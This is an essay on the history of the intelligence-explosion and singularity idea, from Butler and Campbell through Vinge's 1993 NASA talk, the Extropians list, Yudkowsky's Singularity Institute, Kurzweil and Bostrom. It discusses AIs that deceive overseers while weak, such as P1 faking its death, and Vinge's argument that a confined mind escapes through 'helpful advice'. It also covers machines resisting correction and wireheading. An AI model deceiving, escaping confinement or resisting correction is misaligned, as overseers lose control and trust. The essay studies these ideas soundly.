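Butler later accused the novelist George Eliot of copying *Erewhon*. In a chapter she published in 1879, machines that repair and reproduce themselves replace humanity and carry on without consciousness. *Babbage Meets Darwin* considers it perfectly possible that she thought of this herself, since she read Darwin's book within days of its publication and later became his friend. In the late 1860s, the economist Alfred Marshall had also told a Cambridge discussion club about a machine that makes slightly varying copies of itself, so that natural selection improves them. His paper remained unpublished until 1994. The idea of evolving machines evidently came easily to several people once Darwin's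 theory was widely discussed. Eliot's unconscious machines are therefore poor evidence about the source of Good's "zombie" society of 1970, although the two are strikingly alike.

### Campbell's self-improving machines

The American writer John W. Campbell was 22 when the magazine *Amazing Stories* published his "The Last Evolution" in August 1932. The narrator is a thinking machine, the last of the type that created the superior beings now in charge (Campbell, 1932). According to Variety SF's *John W Campbell, Jr's "The Last Evolution"* (2009), people in the story have built machines that still serve humans and can build better versions of themselves. An alien fleet that has no self-improving machines attacks. Earth's machines then improve themselves at enormous speed and drive the aliens off, but by then every human is dead.

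Boing Boing's *In 1932, John W. Campbell imagined machines outliving humanity* (2026) quotes a scientist in Campbell's story who says the machine can change much more swiftly than life and "overnight leaps ahead to new heights". So Campbell imagined machines designing better machines, repeatedly and very fast, 27 years before IBM issued Good's lecture. He gave no more reason than Good did to think the gains would continue.

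In Campbell's story, however, the danger comes from aliens rather than from the machines, which stay loyal throughout. The aliens wipe out humanity, which had already become idle while machines did all the work.

Good did read some science fiction, since one of the objections he answered in 1965 came from a story. But only a resemblance between their work connects him to Campbell, and resemblance is the weakest grade of evidence.

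### Obedience, rivalry and hiding

Three later stories each contain a worry that AI researchers took up decades afterwards. All three are in lukeprog's timeline, although only two involve self-improvement.

The machines in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) have orders "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". They obey so thoroughly that they interfere with every part of life and lobotomise people who resist. The machines are following their instructions, not revolting, and the story involves no intelligence explosion. In 1959 Good wrote that the important thing was to give machines the aim of serving human beings, but Williamson's machines have that aim and the result is still horrible.

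In *Colossus* (1966), by the British novelist D. F. Jones, the United States and the Soviet Union each build a superintelligent computer. According to lukeprog's summary, one of them improves itself enough to take control of the planet. In the novel, the two computers also make contact and join forces. Good had predicted something very similar in 1962, a summit conference between the American and Russian machines, and had expected it to turn out well. Self-improvement matters less to Jones's plot than it seems to, because Colossus already commands the American nuclear missiles and could have used them to blackmail the world without becoming any more intelligent.

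In the same year, according to lukeprog, the non-fiction writer Cade set out the political problem more carefully. A government that withholds data from such a machine will get poor advice, while one that gives it everything has in effect surrendered control of the country. But a country governed well by the machine will dominate the others, so somebody will eventually build it.

Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P1* (1977) is the clearest case of self-improvement after Campbell's. The program P1 at first learns only to break into computers and spread. Later it works out how to increase its own intelligence and starts to protect itself and gather resources. It fakes its own death to grow in secret, then turns on people.

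| Work | Who improves the machines | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|
| Butler, 1863 and 1872 | People, over ages | They become dependent |
| Čapek, 1920 | People | The robots revolt and kill them |
| Campbell, 1932 | The machines | They grow idle, and die in an alien war |
| Williamson, 1947 | Nobody, once the inventor has finished | The machines protect them too well |
| Jones, 1966 | People, then the computer | They obey a computer with missiles |
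| Ryan, 1977 | The program | The program deceives them and then attacks |

Wilks, an AI researcher, thinks that stories like these helped to revive the idea of superintelligence in Bostrom's 2014 book. Bostrom describes an AI that cooperates while it is weak and strikes once it is strong, and Wilks finds it hard not to see the influence of HAL 9000, the computer that kills its crew in the film *2001*. He admits that Bostrom mentions no science fiction at that point. P1 is a much better match than HAL, which doesn't lie low in order to grow, so even if fiction did influence Bostrom, the resemblance doesn't show which story it was. Bostrom's theory has also affected how the novel is described. In 2012, lukeprog summarized P1's plot using terms from Bostrom's book, which had not yet come out, and this makes the novel sound more like the later theory than it may have in 1977.

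### Vinge's stories

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and also wrote science fiction. His story "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee with a computer linked to its brain, appeared in *Analog* in March 1966. Campbell, who wrote the 1932 story "The Last Evolution", edited the magazine. He was therefore in contact with Vinge, who later popularised the word "singularity", but this is no evidence that Vinge had read Campbell's story.

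In "True Names" (1981), a group of hackers face an opponent called the Mailman, who takes a very long time to answer messages. The Mailman turns out to be an intelligent program that an American government agency built to protect computer systems and then left running. It is slow because it lacks the computing power to think at human speed. To fight it, two of the hackers take over so many of the world's computers that their own minds briefly become superhuman.

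In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), people who have skipped part of the future in a kind of suspended time come out to find that the rest of humanity has disappeared. They argue about whether something killed everyone or everyone turned into something else, and the novel doesn't settle the question.

By leaving the event offstage, Vinge avoided a problem he thought every serious science fiction writer now had. Novelists can't write convincing dialogue for characters far cleverer than themselves, so if beings that clever are going to exist within a century, novelists can't write a realistic story set two centuries ahead.

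In January 1983, Vernor Vinge wrote in *Omni*, a popular science magazine, that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reprints the passage in its entry *Singularity*. Once people had created such intelligences, Vinge wrote, history would reach "a kind of singularity", as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He added that to keep a distant future intelligible, a writer had to put a nuclear war between it and the present.

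The limit on prediction that distinguishes Vinge's singularity from Good's explosion began partly as Vinge's complaint about writing fiction. Years later, when Blaschke interviewed him after he had retired from teaching, Vinge still justified the name by claiming that people living before the singularity cannot know what the world will be like after it.

### The talk at NASA's symposium

Vinge gave his ideas their best-known form at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute held on 30 and 31 March 1993. In the talk, Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, listed four ways in which technology might produce superhuman intelligence:

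1. Computers could become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. Large computer networks, together with their users, could wake up as a single superhuman entity.
3. Links between people and computers could become so close that the users would count as superhuman.
4. Biologists could improve the human brain.

The first three depend on better hardware, which had been improving steadily for decades. Vinge therefore expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in March 2023, but 2030 is still four years away.

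Vinge saw no reason why a greater intelligence would not create still greater ones in less and less time. He explained the speed by comparing natural selection, which has to try things out in the real world, with people, who can try them out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that much faster minds would bring another jump of that size. This is more of an argument than Good's "unquestionably", but it supports one big jump better than it supports an endless series. The move from natural selection to thinking was a change of method, while a faster thinker still thinks the way people do.

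Vinge also described what the world would look like if he was wrong. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants accepted an estimate that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, in which case the computers of the time might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If so, Vinge said, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work. People would have very powerful computers that never woke up, and the period might look like a golden age.

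Vinge thought, however, that nobody could prevent the singularity if it was possible. He argued that each step in automation gives such an advantage in business, war and even art that a country that bans it only ensures that someone else gets it first. Cade had reached the same conclusion in 1966 when writing about rival governments.

### Why a locked room would not work

Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, had suggested that people could physically confine superhuman machines or bind them with strict rules and still use their results. Vinge called this Good's ultraintelligent machine "with a dose of caution" and argued that the plan would fail.

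Vinge asked his audience to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. The prisoner could do a year of thinking in about 32 seconds of the masters' time. Vinge had little doubt that after a few years of thinking, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom.

The word "helpful" matters because the masters keep the prisoner for answers, and each answer they act on lets the prisoner affect the outside world. They can refuse all advice, but then they might as well not have built the machine. In *Technological Singularity*, the slightly shorter version that appeared in *Whole Earth Review* later that year, Vinge (1993) wrote only that the prisoner could find "a way to escape". That wording suggests a break-out and omits the stronger part of the argument, that the prisoner gains influence through the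 advice its masters want.

One weakness in Vinge's argument is that the prisoner has only limited access to data, and thinking faster does not provide more facts about the world outside. The argument is also weak for questions whose answers people can check without trusting the machine, such as a mathematical proof, which is valid whatever the motives of whoever found it. But a business plan or a drug design is much harder to check, and most people would want that kind of help.

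Vinge distinguished a "weakly superhuman" mind, which would only be faster than a human one, from "strong superhumanity", which would be better in kind. He remarked that running a dog's mind at high speed for a thousand years would probably not produce any human insight. The prisoner in the house is only weakly superhuman, so the case against confinement does not depend on what stronger minds could do.

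He rejected built-in rules for a different reason. He argued that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable than unrestricted machines, which competition would favour. He could be wrong if companies and governments agreed on the same rules, or if safe machines worked just as well.

Good had allowed that the machine might be docile enough to explain how to control it. Vinge quoted that passage in full but did not believe the machine would be so docile. He thought it would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. Butler had used the same kind of comparison, but his machines needed their human servants and therefore looked after them. Vinge named human extinction as one possible outcome and thought there could be worse ones, such as a world where minds of human ability are kept as components in larger machines.

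### Amplifying human minds

Much of the talk is about a different route, which Vinge called intelligence amplification. Engineers would extend existing minds instead of building one from nothing. He thought this was probably much easier than AI because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. Even in 1993, he said, somebody with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test.

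Vinge made practical suggestions. Chess tournaments could admit teams of a person and a computer. Software could let a group of colleagues work together as something like a single organism. Decision-support programs could take guidance from their users as well as give it. Researchers could connect computers to nerves, beginning with artificial limbs. He thought the internet was moving fastest and might bring about the singularity first.

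Vinge had hoped that amplification would be clearly safer than AI, but he admitted that he had not shown this. A reader of the draft warned that amplification would create a "rather sinister elite". People also carry millions of years of evolved aggression, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an enlarged human one. Vinge was sure only that these projects deserved consideration and might provide more options.

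Hipple quotes Vinge's 1983 column, in which he wrote that an intelligent computer might still be "part of an entity that includes us", so that the singularity would amplify human intelligence instead of replacing it. In a 2012 lecture, Vinge still talked about people who might "create or become" superhuman creatures.

Most later readers of Vinge kept only the first route, superintelligent AI. Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes his 1983 phrase about intelligences greater than our own and explains it as a superintelligent AI, though Vinge's column had left room for more than AI. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) likewise describes Vinge as expecting ultraintelligent machines to design ever more intelligent ones, and doesn't mention people who improve themselves.

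Chess provided a fairly good reason to lose interest in amplification. Players tried Vinge's mixed teams, beginning with a match that Garry Kasparov played in 1998, and for some years a person with a computer could beat a computer alone. Then the programs became so strong that the person had little to add. If other kinds of work follow the same pattern, amplification would be a stage on the way to AI, not an alternative to it. But chess is an unusually closed problem, and it provides no evidence about improving brains directly.

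### Where Vinge got the idea

The annotated bibliography of Vinge's talk lists about thirty works. It has no entry for Butler, Čapek, Campbell, Williamson, Jones or Ryan. It includes Frank Herbert's *Dune* for its law against making "a machine in the form of the mind of man". Herbert called the revolt behind that law the Butlerian Jihad, and many readers take the name as a tribute to Samuel Butler. If they are right, Butler's call to destroy the machines reached Vinge through *Dune*. Vinge may have known the writers he left out, but a claim that Campbell's "The Last Evolution" influenced him would need other evidence.

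Vinge's NASA talk cites Good's 1965 essay. Klainerman writes that Vinge "adopted" Good's argument, but it isn't clear that Vinge started from it. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vinge said that the idea of the singularity occurred to him on a panel in 1982, and that he looked for precursors when he wrote the NASA talk about ten years later. On that account, he could have found Good's essay after he had the idea.

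A note in the bibliography complicates this. Vinge could not find where Good had published his rule that people should treat their inferiors as they would want their superiors to treat them, but he clearly remembered hearing of it in the 1960s. So he probably knew something of Good's thinking about superior minds long before 1982, though the note doesn't show that he knew about the intelligence explosion. Both pieces of evidence are Vinge's own later recollections.

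### Who said "singularity"

Many histories of the singularity start with von Neumann. Their source is *John von Neumann* (1958), a memoir by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, a close friend who had worked with him at Los Alamos. On its fifth page, Ulam mentions a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in the way people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as before.

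Ulam's sentence does not mention intelligent machines, let alone machines that design better ones. He put the sentence before it in quotation marks, as von Neumann's own words, but not this one, and he did not make clear which of the two men used the word "singularity". Vinge told his audience in 1993 that von Neumann "even uses the term", which goes beyond what Ulam wrote.

Ulam drafted the memoir soon after von Neumann died in February 1957. On 30 December he sent a draft to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, explaining that he had written it in haste. That draft already contains the sentence about the singularity (Oppenheimer and Ulam, 1958). Oppenheimer replied ten days later that he would not change a word. The draft makes it unlikely that an editor added the sentence, but it doesn't show how accurately Ulam later remembered the conversation, which he didn't date.

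Von Neumann's essay *Can we survive technology?* (1955) is better evidence of what he thought about accelerating technology. He argued that the world was running out of room. Faster machines and communications had mainly allowed people to operate over larger areas rather than made things happen sooner, because human reaction times and habits set the pace. By the 1950s those areas had reached the size of the planet, and weapons could destroy whole countries, so there was no room left for further acceleration. He thought the resulting crisis had been visible since the 1940s and would probably grow far worse by 1980.

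This is almost the reverse of Good's argument. In von Neumann's essay, progress is dangerous because people stay as slow as they always were while their tools become more powerful, whereas in Good's, people drop out of the process and no longer limit its pace. The case for calling von Neumann a forerunner of the intelligence explosion should rest on his 1949 lectures about machines that build more complicated machines, not on the remark in Ulam's memoir.

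Vinge himself said that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of "normal progress", whereas Vinge saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. But he quoted the passages from Ulam and Good one after the other, and many later writers seem to have repeated them without distinguishing between them.

The meaning of "singularity" had begun to shift even earlier. In April 1989 *Analog* printed a story by Marc Stiegler in which a character explains that the singularity will come when technology changes too fast for people to keep up. This definition is attributed to Vinge but matches Ulam's use of the word.

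Later accounts combine the two in several ways:

- *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* credits von Neumann's remark with coining the term in its current use, then says that Good and Vinge expected the singularity to take the form of an intelligence explosion. Von Neumann, Good and Vinge thus appear to have predicted one event and to have differed only over the details.
- *Multidimensionality of Legal Singularity* (2020), a paper on AI in law, traces the topic to von Neumann by way of a researcher called "Ulman", and then describes Good's paragraph as its "initial elucidation". Good was elucidating something else.
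- Klainerman traces the 2023 public warning about extinction from AI to Vinge's 1983 column, and gives recursive self-improvement as the mechanism. Good had written about the possible extermination of the human race in 1959. The passages of the column that Hipple and the Historical Dictionary reprint say nothing about machines improving themselves, which Vinge did discuss in 1993.

Walsh (2016) is more careful in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, noting that Good called his prediction an "intelligence explosion" rather than a "singularity". He still quotes Ulam, Good and Vinge in order, as part of the history of a single idea.

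Some sources also get dates wrong. The blog Afflictor credits the 1993 talk with coining "singularity", though Vinge had used the word in his *Omni* column ten years earlier. Elon University dates "True Names" to 1983 instead of 1981. History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* dates the *Omni* column to January 1993 instead of 1983, and reports that Vinge applied the word to the first "ultraintelligent machine", which is Good's term.

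The correct date of the column is January 1983. Vinge gave that date in the bibliography of the talk and again in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, where he called the column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) includes a scan of the page.

The ten-year error matters because the Extropians started their mailing list in 1991. Vinge's column on the singularity had been in print for eight years by then, but anyone who relied on the wrong date would conclude that the Extropians could have been discussing the idea before he published anything about it.

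## The Extropians mailing list and the Singularity Institute

The Extropians were technological optimists, most of them American, who wanted to live forever, enlarge their minds and abolish most government. They meant "extropy" as the opposite of entropy. The movement began with a magazine, *Extropy*, which Max More, a British philosophy student in Los Angeles, started in 1988 with a friend who wrote as T. O. Morrow. They made 50 copies of the first issue, according to *The Extropian Creed* by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2000). The email list followed in 1991. More (2001) confirmed in *Re: Diminishing degrees of separation* that another member, Perry Metzger, had started the list, although Goertzel credits More with getting everything started.

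### The list and its members

The list was small but sometimes very busy. For most of 1993 it carried more messages than the Cypherpunks list, a well-known list for cryptography enthusiasts. Tim May (1996), who belonged to both, wrote in *Noise and the Nature of Mailing Lists* that the Extropians tried to cut the noise with ratings and quotas, and that these turned out worse than the noise. He and Metzger had left by early 1994. That June a subscriber, NetSurfer (1994), teased May by sending the Cypherpunks a copy of *Extropians List Statistics 5/23*, which listed only 24 messages in the latest period.

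The journalist Jim McClellan (1995) visited the group for his *Observer* article *The Tomorrow People*. The Extropy Institute then had about 360 paid-up members and an office upstairs in More's flat, and another 500 people followed the list. McClellan met members who planned to freeze their brains, copy their minds into computers and put the oceans and the air into private ownership.

AI was one of the Extropians' many interests. *Extropy Institute information* (More, 1997) lists machine intelligence near the end of the magazine's subjects, after artificial wombs and ways to abolish income tax. Not everyone in the movement objected to machines replacing people. Goertzel quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, a hero of the movement, who said in 1993 that people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". More imagined benevolent superior beings, and Goertzel thought this contradiction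 was the movement's main weakness. An Extropian who accepted the intelligence explosion argument could therefore take it as good news.

Several subscribers later became prominent. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* (2026), a guide to the archive, names the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, Ray Kurzweil and Julian Assange, among others. The economist Robin Hanson joined when the list began, Nick Bostrom joined in 1995, and Eliezer Yudkowsky joined as a teenager in the mid-1990s. Goertzel knew and argued with some of them, but wrote about the movement as a critic.

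Evans, in *Extropia's Children, Chapter 1*, traces today's AI risk movement, effective altruism and Bitcoin back to the Extropians mailing list. In a recollection published by Roots of Progress, More also describes the list as the source of much that came later, though as its founder he has an obvious reason to see it that way. Bostrom, for one, was already interested in enhancing the human mind when he joined, so that interest can't have come from the list, though others may have.

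### What survives in the archive

It is hard to be more definite because the posts from the list's first five years are missing. Until 1996 the list was private, and subscribers needed an author's permission to forward a post. Tim Freeman (1996) explained in *History/archive of list* that putting the old posts online would mean either getting permission from "a ton of people" or being blamed by them. A public archive for new posts had opened by late July 1996. This fits Muehlhauser's admission that 1998 was probably the wrong year.

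Nobody seems willing to say why the list was private. Freeman once asked someone who knew. That person refused to explain but mentioned AMIX, a defunct online market for information. Freeman guessed that the list had originally been open and that somebody had tried to sell its archive on AMIX. If he was right, the first people to post may not have expected privacy. May also declined to go into the list's history, "for various good reasons".

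It isn't clear whether the posts still exist. In June 1999 a member called Harvey Newstrom told Yudkowsky that nobody had archived the early days and that the archives were unpublished, which suggests that somebody kept some of the private posts but not the first ones. In *Re: Nextropians*, Yudkowsky (1999) compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. In a passage quoted by CryptoCoinsNews, Hal Finney, another subscriber, blamed a policy of "quasi-secrecy". A few fragments survive elsewhere, such as the 1994 statistics, which are in the Cypherpunks archive because NetSurfer forwarded them. Deku-shrub, a LessWrong user, has also pieced together most issues of the magazine from 1988 to 1996.

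Muehlhauser collected the public posts, and in 2012 the computer engineer Wei Dai posted a copy that search engines could read, according to comments on lukeprog's timeline. The 2026 guide makes it easy to browse some 130,000 messages by about 2,000 authors. A former subscriber then pointed out a second gap of about a year and a half between the end of the old archive and the start of the successor list's archive.

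So there is no public record of Bostrom's first year on the list, or of how the Extropians reacted to Vinge's 1993 talk at the time. The archive does contain a long argument from 1998 about the talk.

### The debate of September 1998

In 1998 Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's talk, and 13 did. Vinge replied, and members of the list discussed the subject from 6 to 19 September. Hanson put 15 of the posts on his website. None of them mentions Good, so people were arguing about his idea in the form Vinge had given it.

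More was certain that human-level AI would come, but he doubted that it would lead immediately to drastically superintelligent machines. Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised. His reply, *Human AI to superhuman* (Yudkowsky, 1998), condensed part of a longer text, *Singularity Analysis*. It focused on what he called a seed AI, a first AI designed to understand and rewrite itself. The AI's progress would depend on three quantities: its computing power, the efficiency of its code, and its intelligence, which the other two determine. A more intelligent program can improve its own code, and better code gets more intelligence out of the same computer.

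If human programmers write clumsy code, the program might need a hundred times the computing power of a brain to do anything interesting. If it then learns to match the brain's efficiency, its existing abilities will use only 1% of the computer, leaving 99% for new ones. If the programmers write very efficient code instead, the program might reach human ability on a tenth of a brain's power, have no spare computing power, and stay at that level for years. Yudkowsky thought it could stay there for ten years at most, and he expected a bottleneck followed by "a sharp snap upwards".

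This implies that worse programmers could cause a faster jump. Later writers call the spare capacity a hardware overhang. But matching the brain's efficiency is a single hundredfold gain, and going beyond it requires further gains. Yudkowsky thought the machine would probably find them with the help of nanotechnology, but whether it would was the point in dispute.

Hanson also criticized an earlier and simpler argument of Yudkowsky's, from the 1996 essay "Staring into the Singularity". Yudkowsky argued that computer speeds double every two years or so because people work on them. If computers as clever as people did the work, the first doubling would take them two years. They would then think twice as fast, so the next would take one year, then six months, and speed would become infinite after four years. This works only if twice as much thinking halves the time to the next doubling. Hanson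 pointed out that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without any such effect on computers. He also doubted that hiring twice as many computer researchers next year would halve the doubling time. The population example is fairly weak, since most people don't design computers, and Hanson admitted that he lacked figures on how many do. His point about researchers is much stronger, because if each extra researcher adds less than the last, the gains from machine researchers may run out too.

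Yudkowsky gave up the calculation, replying that he had meant it as an illustration, not a plausible situation, and that the real reason to expect an explosion was positive feedback in general. But positive feedback can also produce steady growth. Another member, Damien Sullivan, noted that engineers were already using each generation of chips to design the next, and asked why adding more of the same would be "explosive, as opposed to exponential". Yudkowsky's last reason rested a large claim on his opinion of his own abilities. At 19, he thought that with the resources of a Manhattan Project and a computer as powerful as a brain, he could build a superhuman AI within five years, and that the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

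These posts already contained much of today's debate. Hanson thought progress in AI needed many small insights that take years of experience to collect, while Yudkowsky expected a few big ones. They were still arguing about this in 2008. Sullivan suggested that companies are already superintelligences of a kind, since no single person can fully understand a Boeing 747 but Boeing can build one. Finney argued that people might predict something about superhuman minds without understanding them, much as a butterfly that knows nothing of human society does well to avoid large animals.

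Vinge was less definite than either side wanted. He described three possibilities: a hard takeoff, a soft takeoff and no singularity at all. He thought the most likely outcome was a very hard takeoff spread across many networked devices. The next most likely was no singularity, because people would never learn to manage complicated software. Hanson had hoped to get a single claim from Vinge but gave up, writing that "singularity" seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Yudkowsky then rewrote the debate in the style of the King James Bible, with each man seeing the singularity "as if he himself had invented it".

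The fifteen posts contain almost nothing about what goals the machine should have, partly because Hanson kept steering the discussion back to speed and one of the earlier comments had already raised the subject. Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless the creators made a serious mistake, and would keep those values however clever it became. He thought its only goal might even be to turn the universe into park benches, a forerunner of his paperclip example, though he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build such a machine.

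### The Singularity Institute changes its purpose

Yudkowsky later traced his interest in the singularity to a page in a book of Vinge's stories containing much the same claim as the 1983 column. His posts from 1998 support this recollection. In them he called superhuman minds "Powers", a word from Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, and compared a slow one to the Mailman in Vinge's "True Names". Together, the recollection and the posts are strong evidence that he got the idea of the singularity from Vinge.

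Yudkowsky wrote "Staring into the Singularity" at 17 and wanted the singularity to come as soon as possible, because a greater intelligence could end poverty and death. On 7 September 1998, as part of the debate, he announced *Coding A Transhuman AI* (Yudkowsky, 1998), a half-finished manual for building such an intelligence. He said More's challenge had prompted the work, and gave it the alternative title "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps". Its list of contents includes a "Prime Directive: No Asimov Laws", referring to the rules of obedience in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. Yudkowsky explained years later that he had then believed a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and do it. On that view, there was little need to build in safe goals and strong reason to build the AI quickly.

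By June 1999, Yudkowsky was calling the machine his "lifegoal" (*Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept*, Yudkowsky 1999). The following May, he announced a new version of the manual in *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (Yudkowsky 2000). He declared in the post that the theory of general intelligence had arrived, and hoped to print the manual in time for a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation. At the gathering, he discussed starting an institute with Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, and Sabine Stoeckel, who later married Atkins. They set up the Singularity Institute that July, and the couple's money paid for Yudkowsky to work full-time.

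The Singularity Institute was founded to develop a seed AI. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky had proposed an institution to bring about the singularity, and in a note added after the founding, he wrote that a private team would now develop the seed AI in three stages. Goertzel, writing two months after the founding, also described the institute as devoted to seed AI. Its purpose therefore differed from that of the association on the dangers of such machines that Good had wanted in 1970. The institute took up AI safety only later, although some later accounts say its founders set it up for that purpose.

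The institute's purpose changed over the next few years. Yudkowsky began to doubt that a clever machine would automatically be good, and in 2001 he published *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length text on how to give a machine goals that are good for people and make sure it keeps them. It discusses several ways this could fail. A machine might seize control of the signal that rewards it and do nothing else, which researchers call wireheading. It might also let a means displace the end, as when people ask it to solve a mathematical problem and it turns the solar system into computers to work on the answer, killing the people who asked.

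The 1998 manual gave instructions for building the machine as soon as possible. By the mid-2000s Yudkowsky thought that anyone who built it before solving the problem of its goals would probably kill everybody, and he came to call everything he had written up to 2002 completely obsolete. In 2004 he proposed that the machine should pursue what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. This avoids making present opinions permanent, but somebody still has to decide how to work out what people would want, and whose wishes count when they disagree.

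From 2005 to 2007 he worked with a few mathematicians on a problem specific to machines that rewrite themselves. Such a machine needs some assurance that its next version will reason soundly, and the obvious assurance is a proof. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, limits what can be proved here. If a formal system strong enough for arithmetic can prove "if *P* is provable in this system, then *P* is true", it can also prove *P*. A system that could prove this about every statement could therefore prove anything, including falsehoods. So a machine that accepts only successors whose reasoning it can prove sound would have to reject even one that reasons exactly as it does. The institute published almost none of this work at the time, partly because it did not want to speed up AI research. "Staring into the Singularity", his earlier essay, had favored moving faster.

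In late 2006 Yudkowsky also began writing almost daily blog posts about how people reason badly. The connection with AI was that if humanity gets only one attempt, it has to avoid mistakes in advance because it can't learn from them afterward.

### How Good's argument changed

Good's machine designs another machine, whereas a seed AI rewrites its own code. New code doesn't have to be manufactured, so each round of improvement can start as soon as the last one ends. But the program has to understand its own design, which Yudkowsky expected to be the main bottleneck. The idea of a machine improving itself this way predates Yudkowsky. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) quotes a 1966 passage in which Minsky predicts a rapid evolutionary process once a machine can improve "both itself and its model of itself".

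In 1965, Good gave no timetable for his intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky's estimate of an hour to a year meant that it might be over in days. His later post *Re: Seed AI milestones* was more careful. He noted that earlier kinds of improvement, such as learning, relied on a process that stayed equally powerful throughout. Their record is therefore a poor guide to a machine that improves the process of improvement itself. Such a machine's progress might be slower than exponential at first and faster later. This is a good reason to doubt any confident forecast of the pace, whether it predicts days or decades.

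The third change concerns goals. Good wrote in 1959 that machines should aim to serve people, and in 1965 he hoped the machine would be docile. Yudkowsky argued that the first machine's goals have to be right before the process starts, because people will have no time to correct them and the machine will resist if they try. This conclusion depends heavily on the speed of the explosion. A weekend is too short for people to test each version, find its faults and fix the next one, but they can do this over thirty years, provided that the machine hasn't learned to hide its faults.

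Around 2006, in a book chapter on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky gave recursive self-improvement as the reason an AI might become more intelligent extremely fast, and cited Good's 1965 essay for it. Good's essay describes the feedback between intelligence and design but not a machine that rewrites itself, though a reader of the chapter would naturally conclude that both ideas were his.

Yudkowsky wrote of "self-enhancing" intelligences in 1998 and of "a self-improving or 'seed' AI" in May 2000, and he was using the phrase "recursive self-improvement" by 2002. The phrase isn't in Good's famous passage or in the passages by Turing, Minsky and von Neumann that Yampolskiy quotes as forerunners. Yudkowsky did a great deal to spread it, but nobody appears to have searched the earlier literature thoroughly enough to say that he coined it. That literature includes work by the computer scientist Jürgen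 Schmidhuber and his colleagues on what they called incremental self-improvement.

Yudkowsky used the term "seed AI" on the list in September 1998, before Karl Schroeder's novel *Ventus* came out in 2000. A reader once wondered whether the concept came from the novel, in which people build a machine that can build a smarter one.

### Kurzweil and the Singularity Summits

Most people who heard of the singularity in these years heard of it from Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for reading machines and synthesisers. His version starts from a trend in hardware, which he described in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He argued that the computing power a dollar buys had grown exponentially for a century, through mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and chips, and that a new technology would take over whenever an old one reached its limits. If that power doubles every year, it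 grows about a billionfold in thirty years. Kurzweil expected machines to match human intelligence by 2029 and put the singularity in 2045.

Kurzweil also expected people to merge with the machines, through tiny devices in the brain, instead of being left behind. His books thus carried on Vinge's hopes for amplifying human minds. In this view, there is no single moment when a separate machine takes over, so there is less reason to insist that its goals be right from the start. Kurzweil answers "Yeah, basically" when an imaginary reader in his 1999 book asks whether humanity is risking its survival for this opportunity.

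Kurzweil's argument is weakest in the step from hardware to intelligence. A billion times as much computing power doesn't make a program a billion times as clever, so he also had to argue that engineers would learn how to use it, which he did by pointing to progress in scanning the brain. The weakness in Yudkowsky's version is that he had no hardware trend to measure his forecast against, since in 1998 he thought a substantial fraction of the existing internet might already be enough for a singularity. In 2007 he sorted the theories into three schools, accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion, which correspond roughly to Kurzweil, Vinge and Good. He wanted people to stop treating them as one theory.

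The Singularity Institute held the first Singularity Summit at Stanford University in May 2006, with Kurzweil as the main speaker, and ran the event every year until 2012. Investors and technologists could hear on the same day that exponential progress would transform every industry and that a badly designed machine might kill everyone. Investors could fund companies on the strength of the first claim without accepting the second.

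Muehlhauser, who ran the institute in 2012, wrote that the Summits had given it much of its access to academic and business elites, though he had an interest in saying so. The Summits didn't bring in its best-known backer, PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel, who gave the institute $100,000 in February 2006, three months before the first one. But other people made contact with Thiel through the Summits, including the founders of DeepMind in 2010.

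## Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence and the universities

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher, began writing about machines cleverer than people while working on a doctorate at the London School of Economics. He had been on the Extropians list since 1995. Over the next two decades he took one of the list's favourite subjects into journals, an Oxford institute and a bestselling book. During that time the argument gained several claims that Good never made.

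### Papers for philosophers

In *Predictions from Philosophy?* (April 1997), Bostrom proposed a new discipline, the philosophy of superintelligence. He saw no reason to treat it as less legitimate than aesthetics. Philosophers would ask whether programmers could make a superintelligent machine philanthropic, whether it could outwit people who had taken precautions, and whether one machine could control another. He thought superintelligence would more likely than not arrive within 40 years.

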